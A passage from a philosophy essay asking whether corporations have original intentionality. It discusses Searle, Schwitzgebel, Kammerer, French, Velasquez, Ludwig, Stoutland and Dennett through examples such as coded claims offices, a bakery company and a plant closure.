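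The workers in these examples don't know what their symbols mean, so switches could replace them without changing the output. Employees usually do understand what they process.

Suppose an insurer's scanner turns customers' claims into strings of code. A clerk who sees K7 on a slip looks up a number in a file. If the file shows R, she stamps the slip, and a colleague who sees the stamp copies the number onto a list. K7 stands for a burst pipe, R stands for cover against water damage, and the bank pays everyone on the list, so a customer with this cover gets her money when a pipe bursts. The clerks don't know what the codes mean, what the list is for, or that they work in insurance.

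On Searle's view, K7 is about burst pipes only because the people who wrote the code meant it that way and the managers read it that way. His opponents can reply that K7 slips appear when pipes burst, that the slips lead to payments for repairs, and that both would be true however anyone read them. Both sides can agree that the clerks contribute nothing to the meaning of K7.

Now suppose that the insurer stops using the code and the clerks read the claims. Ana reads that a pipe has burst in a customer's kitchen and believes it, and Ben finds that the policy covers it. Their beliefs have original intentionality. The entry "burst pipe, covered" in the department's file then leads to a payment. It is less clear whether the *department's* state, which consists of the entry and its effects on what the department does next, also has original intentionality.

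To isolate what the clerks' understanding contributes, suppose the rule book for the code is good enough that the two departments would decide every claim the same way. They then differ only in what the clerks understand and in the notation of their files. If an entry's content depends on its role in the department, the coded entries already had that content, and the clerks' understanding adds nothing to it. If its content depends on the people who use it, the department still derives that content from people, but its own staff, Ana and Ben, now supply what the code's writers and the managers used to supply. Their understanding doesn't turn derived content into original content on either view.

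Real departments would not match so neatly. Ana might query the claim because she remembers that the house burned down last year, though no rule told her to. Clerks who read can catch errors and connect the files to events in ways the programmers did not foresee. If content depends on such connections, this strengthens the case that the department has content of its own. But a sufficiently elaborate rule book could provide the same connections, so on this theory the clerks' understanding matters because of what it lets the department do.

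An ordinary firm also falls outside Searle's argument as he stated it. His first step concerns formal rules, and an instruction such as "query anything suspicious" is not a rule about the shapes of symbols. His memorizing test also fails to give the result he wants. A clerk who took over Ana's and Ben's jobs would understand the claims completely, whereas a clerk who took over every job in the coded office would still know nothing about burst pipes. Searle may be right that the understanding would be hers, and that there is no further thing, the department, to share it, but the Chinese room does not show this.

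The clerks' understanding does not guarantee that the department understands. Suppose Ana knows that the customer's house has been empty since January, Ben knows that the policy does not cover empty houses, and they never discuss it. Each understands their own fact, but the department pays the claim, and it would be strange to say that it knew the claim was invalid. So a group can lack knowledge even when its members have all the pieces, just as a brain can have knowledge that no neuron has. A group that votes can even reach a judgment that none of its members holds. In each case, the result depends on how the parts' contributions combine.

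### Schwitzgebel on the United States

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, accepts the conclusion that Block thought absurd, if materialism is true. He uses "materialism" to mean the view that people are conscious because the matter in them has the right organization. His argument starts from rabbits, which most materialists think are conscious, and from aliens who behave much like people but have a very different physiology. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that such aliens are conscious.

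Some of the aliens Schwitzgebel imagines are "antheads", woolly creatures that look like mammoths, enjoy Shakespeare and converse well. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect understands anything of Shakespeare. He argues that if antheads and rabbits are both conscious, so is the United States, because a conscious being can then consist of many separate animals and need not be very intelligent.

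He roughly estimates how closely its members are connected. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If one cell in 300 is responding to something that other people have produced, that also makes about 10¹⁴ connections. He admits that attention filters out nearly all of this information, and that a computer download would not be conscious however large it was. He puts more weight on the country's organization. It responds to threats, its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its positions.

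Fred Dretske replied, in correspondence that Schwitzgebel reports, that the country's representations are merely conventional because they depend on the conscious states of others. This is the objection that their content is derived. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the United States, unlike a thermometer's users, who are outside it, and that dependence on parts may be harmless. He gives the example of the antheads, whose opinions about Shakespeare depend entirely on the insects.

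The comparison with antheads supports Schwitzgebel less than he suggests. An anthead's insects produce its opinions without knowing what the opinions are about, so they resemble the clerks who work in code. Ana and Ben, by contrast, read the department's files and take them to mean something, much as an outside auditor would. Schwitzgebel is right that being inside the system might make a difference, but the antheads do not show that content supplied by readers becomes original when the readers are part of the system.

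David Chalmers suggested another objection, without endorsing it. Perhaps the country's abilities come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. If two intelligent creatures steered a mammoth's body from inside by talking to each other, it would be natural to say that it contained two minds and not a third. A claims department in which one expert decides everything while an assistant does the filing seems similar. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also belong to a subsystem in its brain, which then passes on the result. He adds that the United States has hundreds of millions of interacting members, while the mammoth has two. His reply works better for a country or a large company than for a small office.

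Searle would say that the antheads and the United States need not be conscious, since they need not have the causal powers of a brain. Schwitzgebel complains that Searle and Block never explain which feature of neurons matters. He is also unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to explain why it is not. He says he doesn't know whether Exxon-Mobil would be conscious too.

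### A rule against minds made of minds

The simplest way to block all these cases is to say that no mind can have other minds as parts. Hilary Putnam adopted such a rule in the 1960s when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that a creature that feels pain cannot divide into parts that each have the kind of organization needed to feel pain, to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain.

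Block does not want to defend group minds, but he finds no acceptable version of the rule. If it excludes only creatures whose parts are all sentient, it does not exclude his robot, whose mechanical body is not sentient. If it excludes creatures with any sentient part, it implies that pregnant women cannot feel pain. He then considers excluding only creatures whose sentient parts play a crucial role in their organization, and tests this version with a story about people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships to imitate the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller who eats and breathes this matter for several years comes to consist mostly of it. Her nerve cells work as before, and Block sees no reason to think she has stopped feeling pain.

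Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam gave no argument for his rule except that he wanted to exclude the swarm of bees. He makes a similar complaint about the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who holds that consciousness is integrated information and that, when one system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. On this view, a big enough election could make every voter unconscious, and a single postal ballot could be enough to cause this without anyone noticing a change in the voters' behaviour.

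François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a whole is not conscious if the only reason it behaves as though it were is that some of its parts consciously represent that whole, and need to do so to play their role in it. The rule allows antheads and Block's traveller to be conscious, since neither the insects nor the tiny pilots need to think about the creature they make up. Oddly, it also does not rule out consciousness in the claims office that works in code, whose clerks need no idea of the department to do their jobs. But it does rule out consciousness in the office where people understand their work, if Ana and Ben can do their jobs only by thinking about what the department owes its customers.

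Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of such a rule he has seen, but raises a difficulty about what a part "needs". He imagines Leo, who monitors underwater video for a conscious group. One day Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he remembers that the group depends on him. His work now requires a thought about the group, so under the rule the group apparently stops being conscious of what the cameras show, although its behaviour has not changed. When Leo feels better, the group's experience returns. Kammerer could demand a stricter kind of need, but Schwitzgebel doubts that anything would then meet it.

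Kammerer also defends the rule by arguing that nobody should ascribe consciousness to a group when the mental states of its members already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel thinks this argument would also rule out consciousness in people, since the activity of a person's cells might in principle explain everything the person does. If Kammerer restricts the principle to groups, it looks chosen to get the answer he wants. Explaining a group's behaviour through its members is not always simpler, either. An army may have landed at a certain beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital, and an account of every general's and private's motives would be far more complicated.

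The charge of arbitrariness is fair against Putnam but weaker against Kammerer, who tries to explain why a driver and a car do not together make a second mind. Both rules concern consciousness, though, so a critic of corporate belief who does not tie content to consciousness needs a rule about content. Something with derived content can have parts with content of their own, as an atlas about a country has pages that are each about a county. The critic would have to explain why something with original content cannot.

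## How institutions are made, on Searle's account

A critic of corporate belief can also start from Searle's account of institutions, on which a company exists only because people accept that it does. The critic might add that the company's beliefs and intentions exist in the same way. Searle developed the account in a 1990 essay on acting together and two books, *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010).

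### Why "we intend" is not a sum of "I intend"

Collective intentionality consists of attitudes that people hold as a "we", as when two people intend to carry a sofa upstairs together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, Searle introduced the term in this sense in his 1990 essay, *Collective Intentions and Actions*. The essay begins with the intuition that "we intend" is primitive, meaning that no combination of "I intend" attitudes adds up to it.

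Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes Searle's first example, in which people sitting in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, they are dancers in an outdoor ballet who run to the same spot because the choreography requires it. Their movements could be identical in both cases, but only the dancers are doing something together, so the difference must lie in what they intend.

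On an analysis like the one Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed, the dancers act together if each intends to do her own part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they all believe this. Searle's counterexample, which Tieffenbach (2013) retells in *Invisible-hand explanations*, concerns businessmen who learned at business school that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests. Each sets out to help humanity this way and knows that the others intend the same. They have a common goal and know it, but they are not acting together. Searle thinks they would need some sort of pact to have a collective intention.

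Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, replies that each businessman could be selfish only because it is best for him, with the benefit to humanity as a side effect. But this changes the example, since Searle's businessmen do aim at the good of humanity, and the trouble for the analysis is that sharing this aim still does not make them act together. Zaibert's stronger point is that a single counterexample does not rule out every analysis, and Searle concedes that he has not shown that every analysis must fail. If a pact makes the difference, a defender of the reduction can try adding one to the conditions, provided they can explain what a pact is without relying on the collective sense of "we".

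### Why the intention stays in individual heads

Searle denies that a group does the intending, and Ludwig quotes two constraints that he places on any account of collective intention. The first is that society consists of nothing but individuals, so there is no group mind, and all consciousness is in individual brains. The second is that what a person has in mind cannot depend on whether he is right about his surroundings. A man who merely hallucinates a partner can therefore have the same "we intend" as a man who has one. The "we" is part of the form of a thought that belongs to him alone.

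To show how an individual can have such an intention, Searle describes two cooks making hollandaise sauce. Jones stirs while Smith pours. On Searle's view, Jones has one complex intention, roughly that *we* make the sauce by means of *my* stirring, and Smith has a matching intention about pouring. Someone who fires a gun by pulling the trigger also has a single intention with a goal and a means, but the cooks' goal is collective while each one's means is individual. It would not be enough for Jones to intend only to stir and Smith only to pour, because Jones might just be taking advantage of the fact that someone is pouring.

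Zaibert charges that this does not fit Searle's own philosophy of mind. In *Intentionality*, Searle sharply distinguishes intentions from beliefs and desires. A person can want tomorrow to be sunny but cannot intend it, because the weather is beyond her control. Her wish to have her house painted comes true whoever paints it, but her intention to paint it is fulfilled only if that intention leads her to do the painting. Zaibert doubts that a collective goal can meet such conditions. He imagines that Smith pours, Jones fails to stir, and a wobbly table and gusts of wind happen to mix the sauce. Smith will probably be satisfied, so perhaps he only desired, rather than intended, that they make the sauce. Zaibert adds that Searle's analysis of the cooks has the same structure as his analysis of the gun, apart from the word "collective", which was what needed explaining.

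The sauce example is not decisive. People often intend things that depend on others, such as selling a house, and Smith can be pleased with the sauce even though his plan failed. The complaint about the word "collective" is harder to answer, and one of Ludwig's cases strengthens it. Three inmates of widely separated institutions each dream that an angel orders them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. They escape, plant explosives at different points, and by coincidence set them off at the same time. Each has the kind of intention Searle describes, but it seems wrong to say they intentionally blew up the bridge together. Searle could add that people who act together must be suitably connected, but that condition would concern their relations as well as what is in their heads.

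None of this gives a corporation intentions of its own. Zaibert accepts fewer collective attitudes than Searle does, and agrees with him that there are no collective minds. If a bakery's staff intend to open a second shop, on Searle's account each of them has that intention, and the bakery has no further intention of its own.

### X counts as Y in context C

Searle distinguishes brute facts, such as the existence of the earth, from institutional facts, such as the existence of Utah, which depend on human institutions. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he explains institutional facts through collective intentionality, the assignment of functions, and constitutive rules.

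Searle defines a status function as one that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. He thinks people assign functions to tools too, but a knife cuts because of its physical structure. To show how a status function can arise, Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall crumbles until only a line of stones remains, which anyone could step over, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as a boundary and stay on their own sides. The stones now work as a boundary only because people accept them as one. His usual example is a twenty-dollar bill, which can pay for a meal only because people accept it as money.

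Constitutive rules determine which things have which status, and Searle states them in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper with certain features (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). He contrasts them with regulative rules, such as the rule to drive on the right, which govern things people could do without the rules. Owning land, by contrast, is impossible without rules about what counts as owning it.

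In Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange named after Searle's book, the philosopher Barry Smith objects that people can count something as Y and be mistaken. If a forger floods Albania with fake dollars, the Albanians may treat them as dollars, but they are still fake. Searle answers that a real bill is one that meets the criteria people accept for being a dollar, and the forgeries fail those criteria however many shopkeepers take them. People accept a general rule rather than each bill separately, so whether a particular bill satisfies the rule can be a matter of fact unknown to everyone involved.

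A status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorizations. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), he says that all institutional facts carry such powers, and that the powers matter because they give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to write an article has a reason to write it even if she would rather not, and even if most other people break their promises. Searle grants hyenas collective intentionality because they can hunt together, but as far as anyone knows they have no obligations.

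### Founding a limited company

Suppose that Mara and Tom want to run a bakery through a limited company. In outline, the founding goes like this on Searle's account:

1. People already accept a body of company law. One of its rules is, in effect, that registering certain documents with a certain office counts as creating a company.
2. Mara and Tom sign the documents and submit them.
3. An official enters the company in the register. She can do this only because she has a status of her own, which other rules give her. Searle sees no vicious circle here, because the context C may itself include institutional facts, just as a wedding may require a qualified official.
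4. The company now exists and has deontic powers. It can own an oven, owe money and make contracts, and its directors can sign for it. Mara and Tom are not ordinarily liable for its debts.
5. The company continues to exist for as long as people recognize it. Most of them have never heard of the bakery, but they accept the rules that give it its status.

In the case of a company, it is unclear what the X in the formula is. When people make paper into money, the paper receives the status, but here nothing seems to receive the status of being the company. The registration certificate only records that the company exists. The oven can't be the company, because the company owns it. Mara and Tom can't be the company either. In a passage from *Making the Social World* quoted in *Tony Lawson's Theory of the Corporation* (Deakin 2017), Searle points out that if any people *were* the company, they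 would have to accept its liabilities, which limited liability is meant to prevent.

Smith had raised the problem of the missing X about other things, especially money in a bank account. Searle had written that such money takes the form of magnetic traces on a computer disk. Smith objects that the traces only represent money and that no one can buy anything with them. An IOU likewise records a debt without being the debt, and many debts exist without any record.

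In his reply to Smith, Searle concedes that he was wrong about the disk, but denies that this damages his theory. He calls the formula a "mnemonic" for the idea that people can give things functions that their physical structure does not provide. An X may be needed to create a status, but it does not have to exist afterwards. For example, the obligation created by a promise continues after the words have been spoken. Similarly, a corporation needs no physical realization once someone has created it, and "may be just a set of status functions".

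By 2010 Searle had put this in terms of declarations. A declaration is a speech act that makes something the case by representing it as the case, as when a chairman adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Most declarations that create a status give it to some person or object. When people found a company, they create a status that no existing person or object bears. Registering the bakery is still an event that counts as creating the company, but that event is not the company.

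The answer removes the difficulty, but it also means that the formula does not describe every institution. Others think that Searle has left something out. Tony Lawson, whose view Deakin sets out, holds that the law gives the status of a person to a community, such as a group of people organized to run a business, and that this community must exist or at least be in prospect. Goto (後藤), in *社会的存在としての「会社」* ("The company as a social being"), objects that Searle comes very close to treating the company as a legal fiction and leaves the real basis of its power unclear.

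Deakin points out that Lawson's view does not match the details of company law. Corporate groups commonly include companies that employ nobody and exist only to hold assets, and in many countries one person can be a company's only shareholder and only director. He suggests reading Lawson as describing how business corporations arose, or what they are normally like. Searle therefore seems right about what it takes to create the legal person, while Lawson is right that a working company also has an organization. Lawson's point matters more for the question of belief, because a company can be registered with no staff, no records and nothing to do.

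### What acceptance can and cannot supply

Acceptance makes a corporation a legal person with rights, duties and powers. These are real, and a supplier who ignores them may lose in court, but acceptance does not give the corporation a mind. In his reply to Smith, Searle remarks that when he is alone in his room, it contains a citizen, an employee of the State of California, a licensed driver and a taxpayer, but only one object, himself. None of these statuses gives him his thoughts, which he would still have if he lost all four. If declaring someone a citizen does not give them a mind, there is no reason to think that registering a company gives it one.

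A status does not supply abilities either. Seumas Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, describes a fully accredited surgeon who cannot operate and leaves the work to his colleagues. The man has all the rights and duties of a surgeon, but Miller says he is not really one. Searle can reply that the man is a surgeon in law, and the choice of word is not important. However much people accept him as a surgeon, he still cannot remove an appendix. A thing can also perform a function without the status, since people might pay for goods with rare shells without anyone having rights or duties concerning the shells.

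Miller also criticizes Searle's claim that people impose intentionality on objects as either false or trivial. It is false if it means that something is a screwdriver because people take it to be one. In Miller's example, members of a hippie community on drugs see an ice cream cone as a screwdriver, but it will not turn a screw. The claim is trivial if it means only that people have intentions when they design and use tools.

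This criticism works better for tools than for money, because Searle makes the substantial claim that money could not function if people did not accept it. Miller replies that acceptance adds nothing to use, because people accept dollars simply by exchanging them and accept a leader by obeying her. But as Searle observes, people can recognize an obligation and still not act on it, so acceptance cannot consist only in what they do.

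Miller's dilemma is more damaging to the idea that people impose beliefs on a company. If this means that a company has whatever beliefs people think it has, a false rumour about its beliefs would become true once people believed it. If it means that people set up the company's procedures for certain purposes, nobody will disagree, but this shows only that the procedures are derived in origin.

### From existence to content

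A critic might nevertheless use Searle's account to argue as follows:

1. A company exists only because people accept that it does.
2. Therefore, a company believes and intends only what people accept that it believes and intends.

The conclusion does not follow, because even if an institution exists by acceptance, much of what is true of it does not depend on what anyone thinks, just as the depth of a recession does not. Chess exists only because people accept its rules, but White may have a forced win in a position that every player in the hall thinks is drawn. A company's debts also exist by acceptance, yet it can owe more than it owns while its directors and auditors all think it is sound. These examples do not involve content, but they show that the argument needs the further premise that content is one of the things acceptance determines.

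That premise is plausible for some corporate content. Under the bakery's rules, a recorded vote of its directors counts as the company's decision. Suppose the directors vote to open a second shop. The words in the minutes mean what they do because of how people use English, and the vote counts as the company's decision because people accept the rule. If a company's decisions were nothing more than this, their content would be derived.

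Suppose the minutes also record the company's view that demand for rye bread is falling. Meanwhile, a routine that nobody has reviewed for years increases the order for rye flour whenever the shelves empty early. This has happened for months, so the bakery makes more rye bread each week, and no one has noticed the conflict. If acceptance determines what the company believes, it believes that demand is falling. If a belief's content depends on how it guides action, the company arguably believes that demand is rising, although nobody accepts that it believes this. Searle's account of how the company came to exist does not determine which answer is right.

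The critic can reply that a company, unlike a taxpayer, has no X. The taxpayer is a person, who can have thoughts that do not come from her status. If a company is just a set of status functions, nothing about it seems able to have content from any other source. This is convincing for a registered company with no staff or records. The bakery, however, also has bakers, files and routines, which affect one another and determine how much bread it makes. Together they make up an organization that buys flour and bakes bread, though they are not the legal person, which could survive the replacement of them all. A declaration created the legal person but not the connections between the organization's parts, so we cannot conclude from it that the content of the organization's states comes from acceptance.

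The critic may also deny that the ordering routine is about demand at all, but that would mean calling its intentionality as-if rather than derived.

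## The claim that corporate intentions are only "as if" intentions

The best-known argument that a corporation has intentions of its own comes from *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, a 1979 article by the philosopher Peter French. Manuel Velasquez and Kirk Ludwig both reject French's conclusion. Velasquez thinks no company literally has an intention, while Ludwig thinks sentences about what a company intends are often literally true, but are about people.

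The sentence "The company intends to close the plant" could describe a hypothetical tyre manufacturer whose five directors can close a plant by majority vote. The company's written policy is to close any plant that has lost money for three years. The plant in Ashby has done so, and the directors vote three to two to close it. One of the three, Dunn, votes yes only because a property developer who wants the land has bribed him.

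### French's internal decision structure

According to French, a company has an internal decision structure made up of an organization chart and a set of recognition rules. The chart shows who holds which position and who can decide what. The rules let people tell when a decision is the company's and not just something its staff did. Some are procedural, such as the rule that a majority vote at a properly called meeting is decisive, and others are the company's basic policies.

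French combines this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have many descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He does only one thing, and it is an action because it is intentional under at least one of these descriptions. Similarly, when three directors vote yes, the company's structure makes the same event the company's decision to close the plant. If the decision implements an established policy, French thinks people can properly say that "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief" caused it. Here the desire would be to stop running plants that lose money, and the belief would be that Ashby is one of them. French therefore takes the sentence to be literally true, with the company as its subject.

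A company's reason for acting can differ from its members' reasons. Dunn votes to close the plant because of a bribe, but the company closes it because it loses money. French discusses a similar case, in which an executive takes a bribe to vote for joining a uranium cartel, and treats the executive's responsibility and the company's as separate questions.

But Dunn's case is also a problem for French's account. The motion would have failed without Dunn's vote, and he did not care about the policy. The decision conforms to the policy, but it is doubtful that a corporate desire caused it. French could reply that the policy brought the proposal to the board. But in another company the developer might have arranged that too, and the vote would still implement the policy. Conformity to a policy is therefore not enough to show that the policy works as a desire does. French also concluded that corporations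 are "full-fledged moral persons" with the usual rights and duties. That is a much bigger step than attributing desires to them, since a dog can want to go out without having any duties.

### Velasquez on causes and "as if" intentions

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2003), Velasquez argues that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a corporation does. He also argues that people who attribute intentions to a corporation are always attributing "as if" intentionality, either descriptively or prescriptively. He and Vikram Bhargava later compared corporations with AI systems in this respect.

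The dispute has practical consequences for who is blamed when a company does wrong. Velasquez draws on press reports about National Semiconductor, a chip manufacturer that pleaded guilty in 1984 over a scheme to fake tests on its products. If such a company is a separate moral agent, it might take the blame while the people who faked the tests escape it.

Velasquez also finds an elementary mistake in a central argument for separate corporate agents, and traces it to the fallacy of division, which is assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Proponents of corporate agents often infer that a company must be something over and above its people because it can do things, such as close a plant, that no director can do alone. This shows only that the company is not the same thing as any *one* of them. Five people can surround a car without a sixth thing being involved, although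 none of them can surround it alone.

The causal thesis is hard to deny. The directors vote, a manager signs the redundancy notices, an electrician cuts off the power, and no part of the closure happens without somebody doing it. French agrees, since he thinks a company's decision structure incorporates the acts of individuals. The thesis therefore counts against corporate agency only with a further premise, for instance that a company whose members cause everything it does is merely their puppet. *The free will of corporations* (Hess 2014) answers the charge that corporations are puppets of external forces. It holds that some corporations act from their own "actional springs", Ishtiyaque Haji's term for the desires, beliefs and similar states that give rise to an agent's actions. This reply gains support from the fact that a company's directors and policies are parts of it, whereas a puppeteer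 is not part of the puppet. But the reply works only if the company really has such states, which Velasquez's other thesis denies.

Velasquez says that defenders of corporate agency misunderstand both "as if" intentionality, a notion he takes from Searle, and intentional causation. On Searle's view, people carry out an intention only if it causes them to do what they intended. When a manager signs notices for a company, her own intention moves her hand. If the company also had an intention, its intention would have to work through hers, and it is unclear what it would add.

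A descriptive ascription is a claim that a thing behaves as though it had an intention. A journalist who learns that the company has cancelled repairs at Ashby and moved the machines elsewhere might say it intends to close the plant, much as Searle says his lawn is thirsty. A prescriptive ascription is more like an instruction to treat the thing as though it had an intention. For example, lawyers and managers might agree to treat a majority vote as the company's intention. French's recognition rules look like prescriptions, so Velasquez can accept that companies have such rules without accepting that they have intentions.

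Prescriptive ascriptions, however, do not fit Searle's category of as-if intentionality, which has no content at all. The directors' resolution that the Ashby plant will close by June has a definite content, and a manager who closed the plant in Ashford instead would have failed to carry it out. Like the bakery's minutes, the resolution gets its content from people, so its intentionality is derived. Velasquez's label therefore covers two different objections: that the company's intention is only a metaphor, if the ascription is descriptive, and that any real content the intention may have comes from people, if the ascription is prescriptive.

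### Ludwig on sentences about companies

Ludwig's objection starts from grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days, or that we sang it together. The second meaning differs from "I sang the national anthem" only in having "we" as its subject, so the sentence seems to name a group that did the singing. Ludwig calls this a powerful argument for group agents, but he thinks a closer look at the structure of such sentences defeats it. Roughly, the two readings are:

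- **Distributive:** for each of us, there is an event of singing the anthem of which that person is the agent.
- **Collective:** there is one event of singing the anthem of which each of us, and no one else, is an agent.

The readings differ in whether "each of us" comes before or after "there is an event", and the only agents in either are the individual singers. Similarly, if we intend to sing the anthem together, each of us has an intention directed at our singing it together.

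A sentence about a company is harder to treat this way, because "the company" is singular and the company can outlast all its members. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig handles such sentences through institutional roles, which he considers a special type of status function. A director performs her function partly by acting intentionally as a director, whereas a banknote serves as money without doing anything. Ludwig calls functions like the director's status roles. Members can also authorize other people to act for them. When the company's lawyer signs a contract, the company has signed it, because people accept that her signature has this effect.

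On this kind of analysis, "The company intends to close the plant" means roughly that the company's members have authorized the directors to make decisions about plants, and that the directors, in that role, intend that the company's staff close this one. The sentence can be literally true, and the intentions that make it true have original intentionality, but they belong to the directors and not to any further mind.

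The analysis is convincing as long as the people in charge hold the intention. But suppose all five directors retire before anyone acts on the resolution, and their successors have not read it. People might say that the company still intends to close the plant, although nobody now intends it. Ludwig could reply that the statement is false until the new directors adopt the plan, or that it means only that they have inherited an obligation to carry it out. Either answer is consistent, but the second changes the subject from intention to obligation. A similar difficulty arises when a group's procedures produce a judgment that no member shares.

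Ludwig also rejects group minds for a reason that does not depend on grammar. He accepts a form of Searle's connection principle, which ties mental states to consciousness. He thinks a group of people could conceivably give rise to a conscious mind, but that we have no reason to believe this happens, or that speakers assume it when they talk about groups. Someone who rejects the connection principle can dismiss this reason, but still has to show that talk about companies requires more than people in roles.

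### Why a reply to one charge may not answer the others

A defender of French must therefore answer three charges: that corporate intentions are metaphorical, that their content is borrowed, and that there is no subject apart from people to have them.

The directors' resolution is enough to answer the charge that corporate intentions are only metaphorical, since people can follow it or fail to. But people can also follow or fail to follow a recipe, and its content comes entirely from whoever wrote it. To answer the charge that the content of corporate intentions is borrowed, the defender needs something like the bakery's ordering routine, which may be about demand for rye bread regardless of how anyone interprets it. Someone could accept that the routine has such content and still deny that the bakery is a single thing that believes what the routine represents.

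Pointing out that a company exists, owns land and owes money does not answer the charge that there is no subject to have the intentions. A lawn exists too, and the sentence "the lawn is thirsty" is about the lawn, but it is a metaphor because lawns do not have desires.

### Stoutland's defence of social agents

Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, argues that companies, parliaments and orchestras are agents with attitudes of their own. He admits that they cannot walk, jump or weep, and therefore cannot intend to. Some of his arguments apply to Ludwig's later article (2017) as well as to Velasquez.

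Velasquez's worry about intentional causation assumes that intentions produce movements. Stoutland denies this even for individuals. Following Davidson, he holds that a belief or intention is a property of an agent, not an event in the agent's brain. A property can be *causally relevant* without being a cause, if the outcome would have been different without it. For example, when wind blows down a rotten tree that would otherwise have stood, the wind is the cause, but the rottenness is causally relevant. Similarly, a company's intention to close a plant is causally relevant if the manager would not have signed the notices without it. On this view, a company does not need a brain or a nervous system to have intentions.

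This removes one obstacle to corporate intentions, but it does not show that companies have any. An ascription can satisfy Stoutland's condition and still be a metaphor. For example, it is true that the lawn would not have turned brown if it had not been "thirsty", because "thirsty" here just means dry. Ludwig can also accept the statement about the manager, since on his analysis it describes the directors' intentions and their effect on her.

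Stoutland has a better reply to the causal thesis. He moved his body in thousands of ways over many days while writing his article. Given the right conditions, these movements were enough for the article to get written, but only the fact that he was writing an article unified them. He thinks the same is true of employees who hold meetings, write letters and make decisions while their company is shrinking to concentrate on one business. Their acts are necessary and, in the right conditions, sufficient for what the company does, but what the company is doing explains why they have reasons to act as they do. If he is right, members can cause every corporate act without being the only agents.

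Stoutland's argument about intentions comes closest to meeting Ludwig's analysis. His target is Michael Bratman, who holds that you and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends *that we* do it, each intends this because of both our intentions, and all this is common knowledge between us. Stoutland objects that one person cannot intend another's action, only an action of her own that might bring it about. Applied to Ashby, his argument runs as follows:

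1. An agent can intend only to do something herself.
2. So agents can fulfil only their own intentions.
3. The company closes the plant, and no individual does.
4. So if closing the plant fulfils an intention, it is the company's intention.

Ludwig also describes members as intending that their group do something, so step 1 is a challenge to him, though perhaps not a serious one. A mother can intend that her children learn to swim. Stoutland, following Wilfrid Sellars, would say this means roughly that she intends to do what is necessary for them to learn. Ludwig can say the same of each director, who intends to do her part in bringing about the closure.

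The main disagreement is over step 3, which Stoutland supports with the example of a string quartet. The harmonies do not belong to any single player, so he says that playing the piece is one action and that the quartet itself performs it. But on Ludwig's collective reading there is also just one event, and each player is an agent of it. Neither view is therefore favoured by the fact that the music cannot be divided among the players. Stoutland needs a reason to think that one action must have one agent, and he asserts this more than he argues for it.

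Stoutland's real-life examples do not supply that reason either. The Minneapolis School Board once appointed a company as superintendent of its schools. It interviewed the company's president but made clear that the company, not he, would manage the schools. Although this seems to require a separate corporate agent, Ludwig could say that the board appointed whoever held the relevant positions in the company, so that the president's successor would inherit the work. Stoutland also replies to individualists more generally that there is no single right way to divide the world into agents, and that individuals are neither more nor less basic than groups. That would allow for corporate agents alongside people, but it does not show that there are any. Ordinary talk about companies can't settle the matter if Ludwig's analysis already explains that talk.

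Stoutland hardly addresses the charge of borrowed content. He comes closest when he asks whether a company knows what it is doing. He adapts Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, which agents have by acting as they intend rather than by observing themselves. If the company decides to close Ashby and its staff close Ashford, the mistake is in what they did, not in a judgment of the company's. If they close Ashby as instructed, he says, the company knows what it is doing simply because they have carried out its decision. Anscombe had made the same point about a shopping list. If a man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, not in the list. But a shopping list has only derived content, so a company's decisions could pass this test even if their content came entirely from people.

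## Dennett's case that human meaning is derived too

Daniel Dennett argues in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and again in "The Myth of Original Intentionality" (1990), that human beings are products of design too, and that their thoughts are about things in the same derived way as the states of the machines they build. Critics who say that corporations and machines have only borrowed content assume that people have original content, which Dennett denies.

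### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett begins with a soft-drink machine built in the United States. A US quarter normally puts the machine's coin-testing mechanism into a physical state that he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Loosely speaking, Q means "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc, or slug, also puts the mechanism into Q, and sometimes a good quarter fails to. These cases are mistakes because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters and nothing else. Nothing in the mechanism itself makes them mistakes, since the same laws of physics explain why quarters and certain slugs both produce Q.

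Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. A quarter-balboa puts the mechanism into the same physical state as a US quarter does. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting a US quarter is the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

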